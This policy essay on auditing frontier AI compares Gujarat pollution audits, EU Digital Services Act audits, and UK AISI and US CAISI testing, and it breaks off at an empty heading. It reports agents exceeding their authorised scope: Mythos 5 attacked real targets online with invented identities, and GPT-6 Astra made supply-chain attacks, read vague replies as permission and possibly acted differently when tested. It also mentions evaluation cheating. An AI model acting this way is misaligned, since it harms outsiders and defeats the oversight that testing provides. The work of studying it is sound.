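The rechecks are the hardest part to copy in AI auditing. Two teams with the same instruments should get similar readings from the same chimney, so a large gap is a sign that one of them is wrong. For some AI tests, such as benchmarks, a second auditor could likewise rerun the test on the same model version with the same settings and compare the scores.

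However, there is no agreed measure of how much a model would help someone build a biological weapon. Two competent teams might honestly disagree, and a recheck would not show which had been lenient. A bonus for accuracy would then reward only agreement, which might encourage auditors to copy each other.

One partial solution is to test auditors with planted flaws. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical scheme in which the person who hires an inspector secretly changes something and sees whether the inspector reports it. An AI regulator could have a developer train a model with a hidden backdoor and give it to auditors without telling them about the backdoor. This would reveal auditors who were careless or dishonest about that sort of flaw, but it wouldn't show whether they judged more ambiguous evidence well.

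Surprise checks are also harder to carry out on AI. Plants in Gujarat knew when the auditors were coming and could have run their filters only for that day, but they did not know when the rechecks would happen. An AI company that controls access to its model usually knows when an outsider is testing the model, and the model may also detect the test.

A lottery also needs enough qualified auditors. In Gujarat, the auditors who volunteered had more capacity than the researchers needed. Few organisations can test frontier AI, and for some dangers there may be only two or three. A lottery among so few gives limited protection, especially after the organiser has excluded those with ties to the company.

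Random assignment can also give the work to auditors who know less about it. In Italy, Vannutelli found that the benefits of random assignment grew with the auditors' expertise, which suggests a possible trade-off between avoiding bias and keeping knowledgeable auditors. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year where auditors need time to learn a client's business. Longer assignments would suit audits of AI companies, but they would also give auditors more time to form ties with the companies.

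Finally, the Gujarat scheme relied on the law, because assigning an auditor achieves little if the company can refuse to let the auditor in. Even though the penalty could be closure, about 30 per cent of the plants filed no report in a typical year. Some were exempt or had shut down, but the researchers found signs that especially dirty plants were avoiding audits.

### A common fund for AI assessors

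*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes a common fund that would choose and pay the organisations that assess frontier models. AI companies would be the main contributors, for example by giving 0.05 per cent of their capital spending on general-purpose AI, and philanthropists could also contribute. An independent non-profit would run the fund with input from industry and civil society. The table compares the plan with the arrangements in Gujarat.

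| Arrangement | Who chooses the auditor | Who pays | Second check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, ordinary system | The plant | The plant, at a negotiated price | Little oversight |
| Gujarat, experiment | A lottery run by researchers | A central pool raised for the study | Engineering colleges recheck 20% of readings |
| Gujarat, since 2015 | A lottery run by the regulator's software | The plant, at a fixed price | Officials scrutinise reports; no on-site rechecks as of 2019 |
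| Koivula and Tlaie's fund | The fund | Mainly AI companies, through the fund | A "four-eyes" rule, without details |

Koivula and Tlaie estimate that a leading company would contribute $10 million to $50 million. At the rough prices Brundage and colleagues give, $10 million would pay for about 17 to 33 audits of the lightest grade, or up to ten of the next grade. If the companies paid, money would probably not be the main obstacle.

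If contributions are based on capital spending, a developer that rents its computers from a cloud company could pay very little while training some of the most capable models. A charge based on total spending on computing, including rent, would be harder to avoid.

The larger problem is the companies' collective influence. Koivula and Tlaie want the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, to bring together the founding members and provide the initial funding. The companies being assessed could then help write the rules on who qualifies as an assessor. The fund would stop any one company from dropping an assessor after a bad report, but the companies could still jointly threaten to stop paying if they disliked the fund's choices.

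Koivula and Tlaie propose several protections, including rotation of assessors, a protected channel for reporting interference and sanctions for companies that retaliate. Rotation will be difficult while there are so few assessors. Sanctions are also weak if a company can leave the fund. The plan calls for sufficient access and secure places to work, but a fund without legal powers can't force a company to provide them.

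A law could make contributions compulsory, put a public body in charge of the draw and require companies to admit the assessor. The assessors would then be publicly appointed auditors, much like the experts the European Commission can appoint under the EU's AI Act. The public body would still have to find enough qualified people and decide how to check their judgements.

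## Company-paid auditors and vetted researchers under the EU Digital Services Act

Under the EU's Digital Services Act, very large online platforms choose and pay their own auditors, as plants in Gujarat did under the ordinary system. But the Act also gives approved researchers a way to get the platforms' internal data and lets the European Commission, the EU's executive, investigate and fine the platforms.

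These rules apply to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) counts 25 of them, including Facebook, TikTok and Wikipedia. The study is the fullest count of audit results, but KPMG is one of the main auditors.

### The yearly audits

Article 37 requires each platform to hire an independent auditor at least once a year and to give that auditor all relevant data. The auditor checks the platform against each obligation in the Act and gives an opinion, which can be positive, positive with comments, or negative. If the opinion is negative or positive with comments, the auditor must recommend specific changes. The platform publishes the report and either makes the changes or explains why it won't.

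To protect auditors' independence, the Act bars them from selling the platform other services related to the audited matters in the year before or after the audit. They also may not audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row or accept a fee that depends on the result. However, the platform itself has to verify that its auditor is capable and independent, according to EU Reporter's *Commission adopts rules on independent audits under the Digital Services Act*. An auditor can also hope to be rehired for much longer than the three years that Gujarat allowed.

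Three large accounting firms, EY, Deloitte and KPMG, carried out 17 of the first 19 audits (Albert 2025: *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*). The consultancy FTI audited X, and a smaller firm, Holistic AI, audited Wikipedia. Many of the large firms already had business relationships with the platforms, according to Tech Policy Press's *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act's First Risk Assessments*.

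### How often auditors criticised their clients

These auditors often reported that their clients had broken the rules.

| | 2024 reports | 2025 reports |
|---|---|---|
| Services audited | 19 | 23 |
| Negative overall opinion | 84% | 83% |
| Single obligations: positive | 72% | 79% |
| Single obligations: positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Single obligations: negative | 11% | 6% |

The 84 per cent works out at 16 services, although Compact's *From regulation to reality* counts 18 with adverse or qualified opinions. The overall opinions seem harsher than those on individual obligations because a platform can fail overall even if it meets nearly all its obligations.

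The percentages for opinions on single obligations exclude cases in which auditors reached no conclusion. Some of the improvement between the two years could therefore come from auditors who reached no conclusion on an obligation that a previous auditor had marked as negative.

Auditors were most critical where a breach was easy to prove. In 2025, 43 per cent of opinions were negative on the duty to tell people promptly what the platform had decided about content they reported, and how to challenge the decision. Only 5 per cent were negative on the duty to identify "systemic risks", such as threats to elections or to children's wellbeing. An auditor can count late notices but must use judgement to find a risk assessment inadequate. No opinions were negative on the rules for recommender systems, the software that selects what each user sees.

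The auditors also tended to give no conclusion on provisions that the Commission was investigating. Holznagel (2025), in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, lists 14 such provisions in EY's audit of Facebook and six in KPMG's audit of TikTok. The firms reasoned that the Commission might hold important evidence they had not seen. Their industry group, the European Contact Group, had recommended this approach. Albert suspects that they also feared legal trouble if the Commission later contradicted them.

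The auditors' reasoning for skipping provisions that a regulator is investigating is weak. Auditors can always be missing some evidence, and they can say so while still judging what they have. Holznagel finds nothing in Article 37 that allows them to skip a provision for this reason. He also notes that EY credited Facebook with full cooperation, so a lack of access was not the problem.

Auditors have nevertheless continued to leave some duties unassessed. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) found that, in the reports published by December 2026, KPMG again declined to judge TikTok's compliance with several duties, including the protection of minors, and Deloitte excluded seven areas from its audit of the online shop Shein. The Commission's requests for information have mostly concerned systemic risk, recommender systems, advertising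 and minors, so the audits tend to have gaps on the subjects that worry the regulator most.

### The quality of the audits

An auditor has to decide what a law requires before checking whether a company obeys it, but EY's agreement with Meta stated that EY would not interpret the law. Where the Act was vague, EY used Meta's own definitions, so Meta helped develop the criteria for its own audit. For example, the Act tells platforms to suspend users who "frequently" post clearly illegal content, and Meta set the threshold at seven violations in a year.

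This approach can miss an obvious problem. Platforms must offer users a feed that does not rely on profiling, which uses personal data to predict what they will like. Campaigners had complained that the setting for this feed did not stay switched on in Facebook and Instagram. Holznagel found that EY's report did not identify this as a problem, probably because EY had not worked out what a genuine choice would require.

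*Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) compared how auditors checked the same rules at YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. One rule bans advertising based on profiling when a platform is reasonably certain that the user is a minor. EY reported that YouTube distinguished adults from minors with "reasonable accuracy" but gave no figure or method. At Facebook and Instagram, EY accepted the ages users had entered. It gave all three platforms positive conclusions.

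KPMG was more open about the limits of its TikTok audit. It said it could not get enough evidence that users' choices had changed their recommendations throughout the year, and it reached a negative conclusion. Solarova and colleagues see a pattern in which auditors who admit they could not verify something give worse ratings than auditors who make unsupported claims. If they are right, platforms have a reason to prefer less candid auditors.

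Their study covers only the public versions of four reports, and the confidential parts may describe more testing. But other research supports their findings. Zornetta (2026), in *Beyond Self-Reporting*, examined reports on nineteen services and found significant problems in how auditors verified transparency practices. DSA Observatory's *DSA Audits* compared audits of eight platforms on the disclosure of paid promotion by influencers. The auditors found all eight compliant, even though they interpreted the rule differently and some checked it more rigorously than others.

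None of these studies shows how often the auditors were wrong, because nobody has systematically repeated the platform audits the way the colleges repeated audits in Gujarat. There is good evidence that many of the platform audits were shallow and poorly documented, but much less evidence of how many positive opinions were false.

Some rechecks could use automated accounts that imitate users, as Solarova and colleagues suggest. An auditor could set up accounts that behave like 15-year-olds, record the advertisements they receive, and compare them with those shown to adults. This would catch errors that a review of documents would miss. In earlier research that Solarova and colleagues cite, TikTok explained 34 per cent of the videos it showed to some accounts with "You commented on similar videos", although those accounts had never commented on anything.

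### X changes its auditor

FTI's 2024 audit of X was an exception. FTI judged how X managed systemic risks even though the Commission was already investigating this, and it was the only auditor in the first cycle to give negative opinions on the subject. It found basic gaps in how X had assessed its recommender systems, advertising and content moderation. X also claimed to have assessed data-related risks separately but could not produce the assessment.

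X refused to follow FTI's recommendations on these risks, arguing that the law was unclear and that the Commission might reach a different view. It hired BDO, a member of the European Contact Group, for the next audit. BDO withheld its conclusions where the Commission was investigating. KPMG found no negative opinion on any single obligation for X in the 2025 report, but BDO's overall opinion was still negative because of the number of open investigations.

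Albert reads this as a warning of audit capture, in which auditors come to serve the companies they audit. The timing fits, but a company can have legitimate reasons to change auditors, and some EU audit rules require it. FTI still had clients. By 2026 it was auditing the online shop AliExpress, which KPMG had audited first, and it reported that AliExpress had not shown that its protections against illegal and unsafe products were effective enough. It also rated Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors.

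A critical auditor can therefore keep getting work, at least for now. But the X case clearly shows the weakness in Article 37, since a company that dislikes a finding can lawfully replace the auditor before the next report. The Commission could read FTI's earlier report, but FTI had no right to return and check whether X had fixed anything.

### Researchers with official approval

Article 40 lets researchers request unpublished platform data to study systemic risks in the EU. A researcher applies to a national authority, the Digital Services Coordinator. Applicants must be independent of commercial interests, disclose who funds the project, show that they can keep the data secure and commit to publishing their results. If the authority approves, it sends the platform a "reasoned request" for the data. The platform can ask for changes to the request, but it doesn't choose or pay the researcher.

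This makes vetted researchers more independent than the auditors, but their role is much narrower. They get the data needed for one approved project, while an auditor examines the platform's compliance with the whole Act. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022), published shortly before the Act became law, also criticised it for giving access to academics but not to journalists and campaigners, who had uncovered many flaws in algorithms.

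The first audits covered the period from August 2023, but the detailed rules on researcher access took effect only on 29 October 2025. Demand seemed high. In a survey by the Irish regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, 103 researchers planned to apply within a year and expected to make 602 requests, according to Mason Hayes & Curran's *The DSA Two Year On and What's Next*. By 19 May 2026, authorities across the EU had received 49 applications and were still assessing them, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers*.

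Ireland matters most because it oversees 15 of the 25 services. In its guide *Article 40(4) of the Digital Services Act*, from around June 2026, the law firm Matheson still expected the Irish regulator to start issuing reasoned requests soon. So few researchers, if any, had probably received internal data from Irish-supervised platforms by then. It is unclear how many requests authorities have granted since.

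*If at first you don't succeed* (DSA Observatory, 2026) describes an early application for TikTok data, which a team submitted through the Dutch authority on 28 October 2025, the day the application portal became available. The Irish regulator rejected it on 19 February 2026, after about 80 working days, because it failed five of seven criteria. Among other things, the team had not sufficiently proved its independence from commercial interests or its data security. Two of its members had taken part in a pilot of the access procedure, so less experienced applicants may well find it harder. In May, the authorities were still preparing some of their guidance for applicants.

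Platforms' auditors could say little in their 2025 reports about whether access for vetted researchers worked. For about half the services, they gave no opinion on these duties because the detailed rules were not yet in force. The opinions they did give on the procedures were mostly positive, although no researcher had yet used them.

### The evidence behind the fine on X

The Commission can demand information from a platform, open formal proceedings, accept binding promises to change, or impose a fine, all without an auditor's finding. By KPMG's count, it had sent 58 requests for information by January 2026, and 15 of them had led to investigations. Only three of those investigations had concluded, two with binding promises and one with a fine.

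The Commission imposed that fine, €120 million on X, on 5 December 2025, two years after opening the case. *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision* (Pingen, 2026) describes three breaches. X's paid blue tick misled users about who was behind an account, and its public archive of advertisements was incomplete and unreliable. X also obstructed researchers who wanted data that was already public, which Article 40 gives them a separate right to access.

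At first the Commission did not publish its reasons. A committee of the US House of Representatives released an inconsistently redacted copy in January 2026, and the Commission published the 181-page decision some months later. According to *The DSA Showed Teeth Against X* (Alaphilippe, 2026), the Commission had relied on X's internal documents and several packages of evidence from European civil society groups. Alaphilippe works for one such group, EU DisinfoLab, so he has some interest in stressing their role.

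| Source of evidence | Known contribution | Still unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Commission | Obtained X's internal documents and made all three legal findings | How much it tested the platform itself |
| Researchers and civil society | Supplied several packages of evidence | How much weight each package carried |
| FTI, paid by X | Strongest criticism was of risk management, which the fine did not cover | Whether its other findings played any part |

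The last row matters most for the choice of auditor. FTI's best-known findings could not have supported this decision, because the Commission was still separately investigating X's management of systemic risks. The Commission may have used FTI's other findings as background, but Albert stresses that the Commission bases its enforcement decisions on its own legal findings.

Outsiders cannot fully divide the credit, because the Commission presumes that the evidence it collects should stay confidential (Fabbri, 2026, *What the EU's X Decision Reveals About How the DSA Is Enforced*). X itself complains that limits on its access to the evidence harmed its defence (Brandstätter and Hirst, 2026, *Text of EU's X decision sheds light on 'rigid' evidence rules*).

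The audits of other platforms were not much help on researcher access either. In the reports published around the time of the fine, auditors gave no service a negative opinion on Article 40. They reached no conclusion in about a quarter of cases on the right to public data, which X had breached.

Stein and colleagues recorded the regulator as taking part in all three steps of these platform audits. That is formally correct, but as with aviation, it shows little about who does the work. The Commission wrote the general rules and judges the cases it selects, while the auditors do most of the yearly checking, often using the companies' own definitions. The Commission has since also fined AliExpress and the shopping platform Temu, but it can't investigate every obligation at 25 companies each year.

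### What differs for frontier AI

Outsiders could see much of what X did wrong. Anyone could look into how an account got its blue tick, researchers could search the advertising archive and notice the missing information, and people X obstructed could describe what happened. Users, journalists and academics can therefore give a platform regulator useful leads even without official access.

They can do the same for some problems with frontier AI, such as a chatbot that encourages self-harm. But they can't test a model that a company uses only internally or hasn't yet released, or see whether thieves could steal its weights. An AI regulator would therefore depend more on its own staff or on auditors with privileged access than the Commission did. The Commission's separate powers over AI models partly reflect this.

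Speed is another difference. The rejected TikTok application took 80 working days, four times as long as the EU's code of practice considers appropriate for most model evaluations. A developer could replace a model before a researcher got permission to study it, so researchers would need approval in advance, as in the pool of accredited experts that Stein and colleagues suggest.

The auditors' habit of declining to judge matters under investigation would also be more dangerous in AI audits. Users and researchers can keep observing a platform while the Commission spends two years on a case. But if a regulator suspected that an unreleased model could escape its developer's control, and the auditor declined to judge it, there might be no other outsider able to examine the model. Rules for AI audits could require the auditor to reach a conclusion on the available evidence and state what was missing.

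## The UK AI Security Institute, a public body that tests models

Britain already has a public body, the AI Security Institute (AISI), whose own staff examine unreleased models. Its work in 2026 shows that a government can hire people who can find dangerous behaviour in frontier models and report it within days or weeks. But AISI has no legal right to see the models and cannot stop a company from releasing one.

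### Status, money and staff

AISI is a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, so it answers to ministers and is less independent of them than many regulators are. Rishi Sunak's government created it in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. Its founding document, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, argues that developers test their own models without a common standard, and that only governments can run tests that require very sensitive national security knowledge.

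AISI tests models and publishes much of its work. It does not approve or ban models, as Eastern Eye's *UK AI Security Institute Exposes the Most Dangerous Behaviours* explains. In the spring of 2026, its testers needed about six hours to get hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest chatbot, according to The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*. AISI shares such results with the developers, which then try to fix the weaknesses.

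AISI has £66 million a year, more than 100 technical staff and priority access to public computing worth over £1.5 billion. In October 2026 the government promised it another £120 million, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, but it is unclear how many years this covers. AISI's staff is at the low end of the hundreds that Stein and colleagues estimated for a country like the US. Although Britain is a smaller market than the US, it has the same models to test.

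AISI took on 23 researchers in the winter of 2023–24 and had more than 30 by May 2024, according to its early progress reports. Its technical staff has roughly tripled since then. They come from the intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies. Xander Davies, who leads one testing team, told the newspaper that he chose AISI over a technology job in San Francisco. AISI offers recruits early access to several frontier models, plenty of computing power and direct influence on how governments and companies handle AI. A government can offer these even where it can't match a developer's pay.

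Brundage and colleagues doubt whether governments can attract enough specialists. AISI's recruitment is a counterexample, but only one, and it comes from a government that has spent unusually heavily on the problem. How long AISI's specialists stay matters as much as how many join, but it is much harder for outsiders to find out.

### Access by agreement

AISI gets models before their release under voluntary agreements with the major developers. In August 2026 Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, said Britain was the only country outside the US with access to almost every frontier model from the big Western companies, according to IBTimes UK's *Britain Signals AI Regulation Could Follow*.

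The governing Labour Party's manifesto had promised binding regulation of the few companies that develop the most powerful models, but the party had introduced no bill by December 2025, as LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025) complained. Narayan has said that he would consider compulsory testing if it became necessary, according to ITPro's *Reports*. In October 2026 he announced changes to a cyber security bill, but as he described them, they deal with reporting and reviewing serious incidents. The 10 Downing Street statement *We need to draw a line in the sand* shows that at the end of November the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, was still asking companies to be transparent and offering them AISI's help with testing, so access remained voluntary.

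This arrangement's weakness became obvious in September. LBC's *PM acknowledges AI 'risks'* cites a Financial Times report that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from AISI. The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us* quotes a letter in which AISI said Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the US had access to the model, Mythos 5.1. Politico then reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from British testers until the US government had tested them.

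Accounts differ on how much access AISI lost. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* says that the Trump administration had blocked all testing bodies outside the US. British ministers never confirmed a general loss of access, and AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release in early September. On 12 October, after weeks of talks with the US government and the companies, Narayan announced that AISI was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He was cautious about how long this access would last, saying that a country that relies on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*.

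So a foreign government, as well as the company, can influence whether AISI gets access to a model. A British law would only partly solve this. Parliament could make testing a condition of selling a model in the UK, but a developer could release the model elsewhere first. Britain also has no obvious way to compel an American company to hand over a model it uses only inside its American offices.

AISI also has no power to delay a release. It can warn the developer, ministers or the public, and a developer that takes the warning seriously can choose to wait.

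### Claude Mythos Preview in April

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but did not release it to the public, because it feared the model could find and exploit security flaws in networks around the world. AISI was the only government organisation outside the US with access.

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* used two kinds of task. In "capture-the-flag" challenges, each of which tests a particular skill, the model has to break into a system and find a hidden piece of data. A real attack combines many skills, so AISI had also built a simulated company network called The Last Ones. To take it over, an attacker has to complete 32 steps, starting with a search for what is on the network. AISI estimated that this would take human experts about 20 hours, according to the technology site The Decoder.

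Mythos Preview was the first model to take over the whole network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI mainly needed to know whether the model could do it at all, and a single success was enough to show that. Ten attempts are too few to estimate how often it would succeed with any precision, since three successes are compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 7 and 65 per cent.

AISI published its independent assessment six days after Anthropic's announcement. It was able to publish this quickly partly because it had built the simulation before receiving the model. It may also have had the model before 7 April, so testing may have taken longer than six days.

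In May a newer version of Mythos also passed AISI's second simulation, of an industrial control system, which no model had done before. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that AISI was by then building harder tests with active defences.

### The 122 runs with live internet access

In July 2026 AISI was comparing a new simulated network with an existing one, and ran seven models on them 122 times in total. The models acted as agents, working through a task by themselves over many steps. They had live internet access so they could download tools, as a human attacker would. AISI also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests, to measure what the models could do without them.

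In ten of the runs, agents targeted real people and organisations on the live internet without AISI's authorisation. In the most serious case, which involved Anthropic's Mythos 5, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented identities to win approval for it. A human reviewer rejected the code. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm but admits in its *Incident Report* (2026) that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and that this depended on people being alert.

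| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

About a fifth of the Mythos 5 runs contained such an action, but this is a poor guide to how often the model behaves this way. Most of the actions were part of one sustained effort by one agent. That agent also left accounts and instructions online, which later agents found and used, so the runs were not independent.

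AISI had given the agents the internet connection. As Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* points out, they did not break out of their sandboxes, the sealed environments in which testers run them. AISI had accepted the risk of connecting earlier models and, by its own account, did not reconsider quickly enough as models improved. In some runs, a faulty prompt also made the task appear impossible to solve within the intended limits.

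AISI also hadn't told the agents to leave outsiders alone. According to OpenAI, the prompt named the networks that the agents could attack and several systems that were out of bounds. AISI intended the agents to stay within the simulated networks, but a list of a few forbidden systems doesn't clearly rule out everything else on the internet.

AISI responded well once it discovered the problem, stopping the runs within about an hour. But the behaviour had begun on 25 July, and AISI noticed it only on 28 July, when its general security monitoring picked up unusual data transfers. Nobody was watching the evaluation itself as it ran. AISI also had some warning, because on 21 July it had published a study that found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Having just seen models look for unintended routes, AISI should probably have restricted their internet access.

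### Who audits the public auditor

AISI discovered the incident, investigated it and published an account of its own mistakes, along with what the law firm Pinsent Masons describes as a 35-page technical report. It also informed GitHub, the code-sharing platform involved, and other people and organisations affected. This disclosure was considerably more candid than much of what the platforms' auditors published under the Digital Services Act. But AISI was still assessing itself, and it exists because governments did not want to rely on self-assessment by AI companies.

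AISI said it intended to have METR carry out an independent review and was still working out the scope. METR has the expertise, but AISI chose its own reviewer and was negotiating the scope with it, which is the arrangement that makes company-selected auditors suspect. In October AISI published two follow-ups of its own, one on its security changes and one on why Mythos 5 had acted as it did. By 26 October its list of publications did not include METR's review.

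Anthropic also planned to assess how its model had behaved in AISI's runs. Anthropic knows the model better than anyone, but it has an interest in finding that AISI's set-up was to blame, and AISI has the opposite interest. Readers could learn something from where the two analyses agree, though neither would replace a reviewer with no stake in the answer.

The government's planned rules on reviewing serious AI incidents could provide a reviewer for AISI, if they also cover incidents that public testers cause. The reviewer would need access to AISI's full records and should not belong to the department that runs AISI. Members of Parliament can question AISI's directors, but few of the members could tell from the logs whether an evaluation was sound.

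### GPT-6 Astra in September

In its next major test, AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra for supply-chain attacks before its public release. In these attacks, an attacker plants malicious code in software that other people will install. AISI asked the model to carry out a security test with a limited scope and measured how often it attacked software outside that scope. OpenAI's cyber classifiers were again off, but this time the internet was simulated too, so the model could not reach anyone real.

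Astra completed a supply-chain attack in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). AISI then rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope, but Astra still occasionally carried out an attack. It often requested permission first. The automated reply was to use its best judgement, which Astra sometimes treated as approval.

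The main limitation, as AISI acknowledged, is that the model may have recognised the simulation and behaved differently. The July runs were more realistic but put strangers at risk. AISI considers it possible that Astra would attempt the same thing outside a simulation, though OpenAI's normal safeguards are designed to block it.

The results seemed to contradict OpenAI, which had described Astra as better than Sol at staying within its authorised scope. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that in OpenAI's own test Sol went beyond the authorised target 48 per cent of the time and Astra never did. Both sets of results can be correct, because a model may respect the limits of one task and ignore those of another. But OpenAI's test alone would have been misleadingly reassuring. Socket, which sells software security, also notes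 that OpenAI put outside evaluators' unfavourable findings in the system card, the longer technical document that accompanies a model, but not in its launch announcement.

AISI's own report came out on 28 September, more than three weeks after the release began. It is unclear whether developers can review or block such reports under their agreements with AISI. The Astra report suggests that OpenAI does not control AISI's conclusions, but it cannot show that AISI publishes everything, because outsiders might never hear of a blocked report. Even a company that cannot block reports may be able to influence them if testers know it could refuse them access to its next model.

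### Keeping the tests difficult enough

In December AISI published results from Zero Energy, a simulated company network that took five months to build. Unlike earlier simulations, it contained no deliberate route for the attacker to find. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would break it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 it completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

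A typical successful run by the newer model took about 15 hours and cost $168, so a dozen cost about $2,000. The expensive part was the five months of skilled work beforehand. A public body can therefore have enough money and staff and still lack a test hard enough for the newest models.

Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the US security company SpecterOps helped AISI build the network and that the National Cyber Security Centre, another British public body, helped review its design. AISI thus used private expertise to develop the test but judged the results itself.

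Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* notes that AISI had learned from July and ran the December tests with the internet off. But another set-up error gave the models more access to the simulated company's internal systems than AISI had intended. The network also had no security team to respond to an attack. AISI disclosed both facts, and the National Cyber Security Centre warned against concluding that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation. The models' success is still impressive, but the faulty prompts in July and the faulty network in December make a good case for having someone outside AISI check its set-ups before the runs start.

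### Independence from companies and from ministers

Time's *Inside the U.K.'s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) describes AISI's researchers as working away from the conflicts of interest they would face in industry. This is true of their pay, because taxpayers fund AISI. Unlike the auditors hired by industrial plants in Gujarat, it doesn't win business by being lenient.

AISI also has research partnerships with Google DeepMind and Microsoft and has worked with Anthropic on a study of how attackers could corrupt training data. Its chair, Ian Hogarth, is a technology investor, and some of its senior researchers came from DeepMind. These ties give AISI knowledge it needs, and its 2026 reports on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models do not read like the work of a captured auditor. But an audit regime would normally require an auditor to declare and manage such ties.

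Ministers have conflicting aims too. In February 2025, DSIT's press release *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* announced both the AI Safety Institute's new name, the AI Security Institute, and an agreement with Anthropic on using AI to help the economy grow. The department that runs AISI was therefore also seeking a partnership with a company whose models AISI tests. In *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, Kyle said that AISI's scientists did not look into freedom of speech or decide what counts as bias. The department insisted that AISI's work would not change. Even so, the episode shows that a minister can define in a speech what the public auditor will and won't examine.

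In September 2026 AISI's vice-chair, Jade Leung, also became security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce (Cabinet Office, *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*, 2026). This gives AISI a quick way to get its findings to ministers, but it could also make it harder for AISI to criticise a policy she helped to shape.

There is little sign that ministers have silenced AISI. In November its directors wrote to Prime Minister Burnham that there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. AISI published the letter at his request. But the warning helped Burnham, who was then campaigning for an international agreement on AI safety. A report that threatened a large investment in Britain would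 be a better test of AISI's independence. A law guaranteeing AISI's budget and right to publish would make it less dependent on current politics.

### The US centre under three names

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) does similar work with much less money. It started in the Commerce Department as the US AI Safety Institute. By November 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, with a budget of about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of AISI's, according to Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). If a specialist costs $200,000 a year including overheads, the whole budget would pay for 50 specialists and leave nothing for computers.

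The centre tests models for dangers such as cyberattacks and chemical or biological weapons. Like AISI, it has relied on voluntary agreements. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that, under one of these agreements, CAISI's experts examined ChatGPT Agent, a product that can operate a computer for its user, and found two previously unknown security flaws. They first thought the flaws were useless to an attacker, but then found a way to combine them with an attack on the AI itself. The combined attack worked about half the time and could have let someone take control of the computer the agent was using. A small public team can evidently find problems a developer has missed, at least when the developer cooperates.

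The two institutes jointly tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI in late 2024 and published a joint assessment of the cyber abilities of another model, Kimi K3, in July 2026. The White House's reported request to keep new models from British testers came only two months later.

The leading developers are American, so they have more reason to listen to the US government than to Britain's. But the US testing programme is also more exposed to a president's priorities. In August 2026 US officials were trying to persuade companies to accept security tests, which would probably still be voluntary. In September Donald Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. A government that takes this view could easily expand, redirect or neglect a small testing centre.

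Political favour is a further risk. According to the blog post *GPT 6 Astra goes critical and OpenAI keeps the key* (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Axios in September that the government trusted Anthropic because the company had "done what we asked". Two days later a Pentagon official said that Anthropic remained a "supply chain risk", a label it had received after refusing to let the military use its models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. When officials publicly judge developers by their obedience, a developer can plausibly call a bad report from a government tester a punishment, and a good report may look like a reward. These events do not show that the centre has changed a finding to suit anyone.

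## The EU AI Act and experts appointed by the Commission

The EU's AI Act gives the European Commission a legal right to examine frontier models, which AISI lacks. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand access to a general-purpose AI model, appoint outside experts to evaluate it, and fine a company that refuses. By late November it had sent companies two rounds of questions, but there was no public sign that it had evaluated a model.

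The Commission enforces these rules through its AI Office. They apply to a model's provider, usually the company that developed it. Every provider must document its models and publish a summary of the training material, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). Providers of the most advanced models, those with "systemic risk", must also test them for dangers, reduce those dangers, protect them from intruders and report serious incidents.

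### How an evaluation would work

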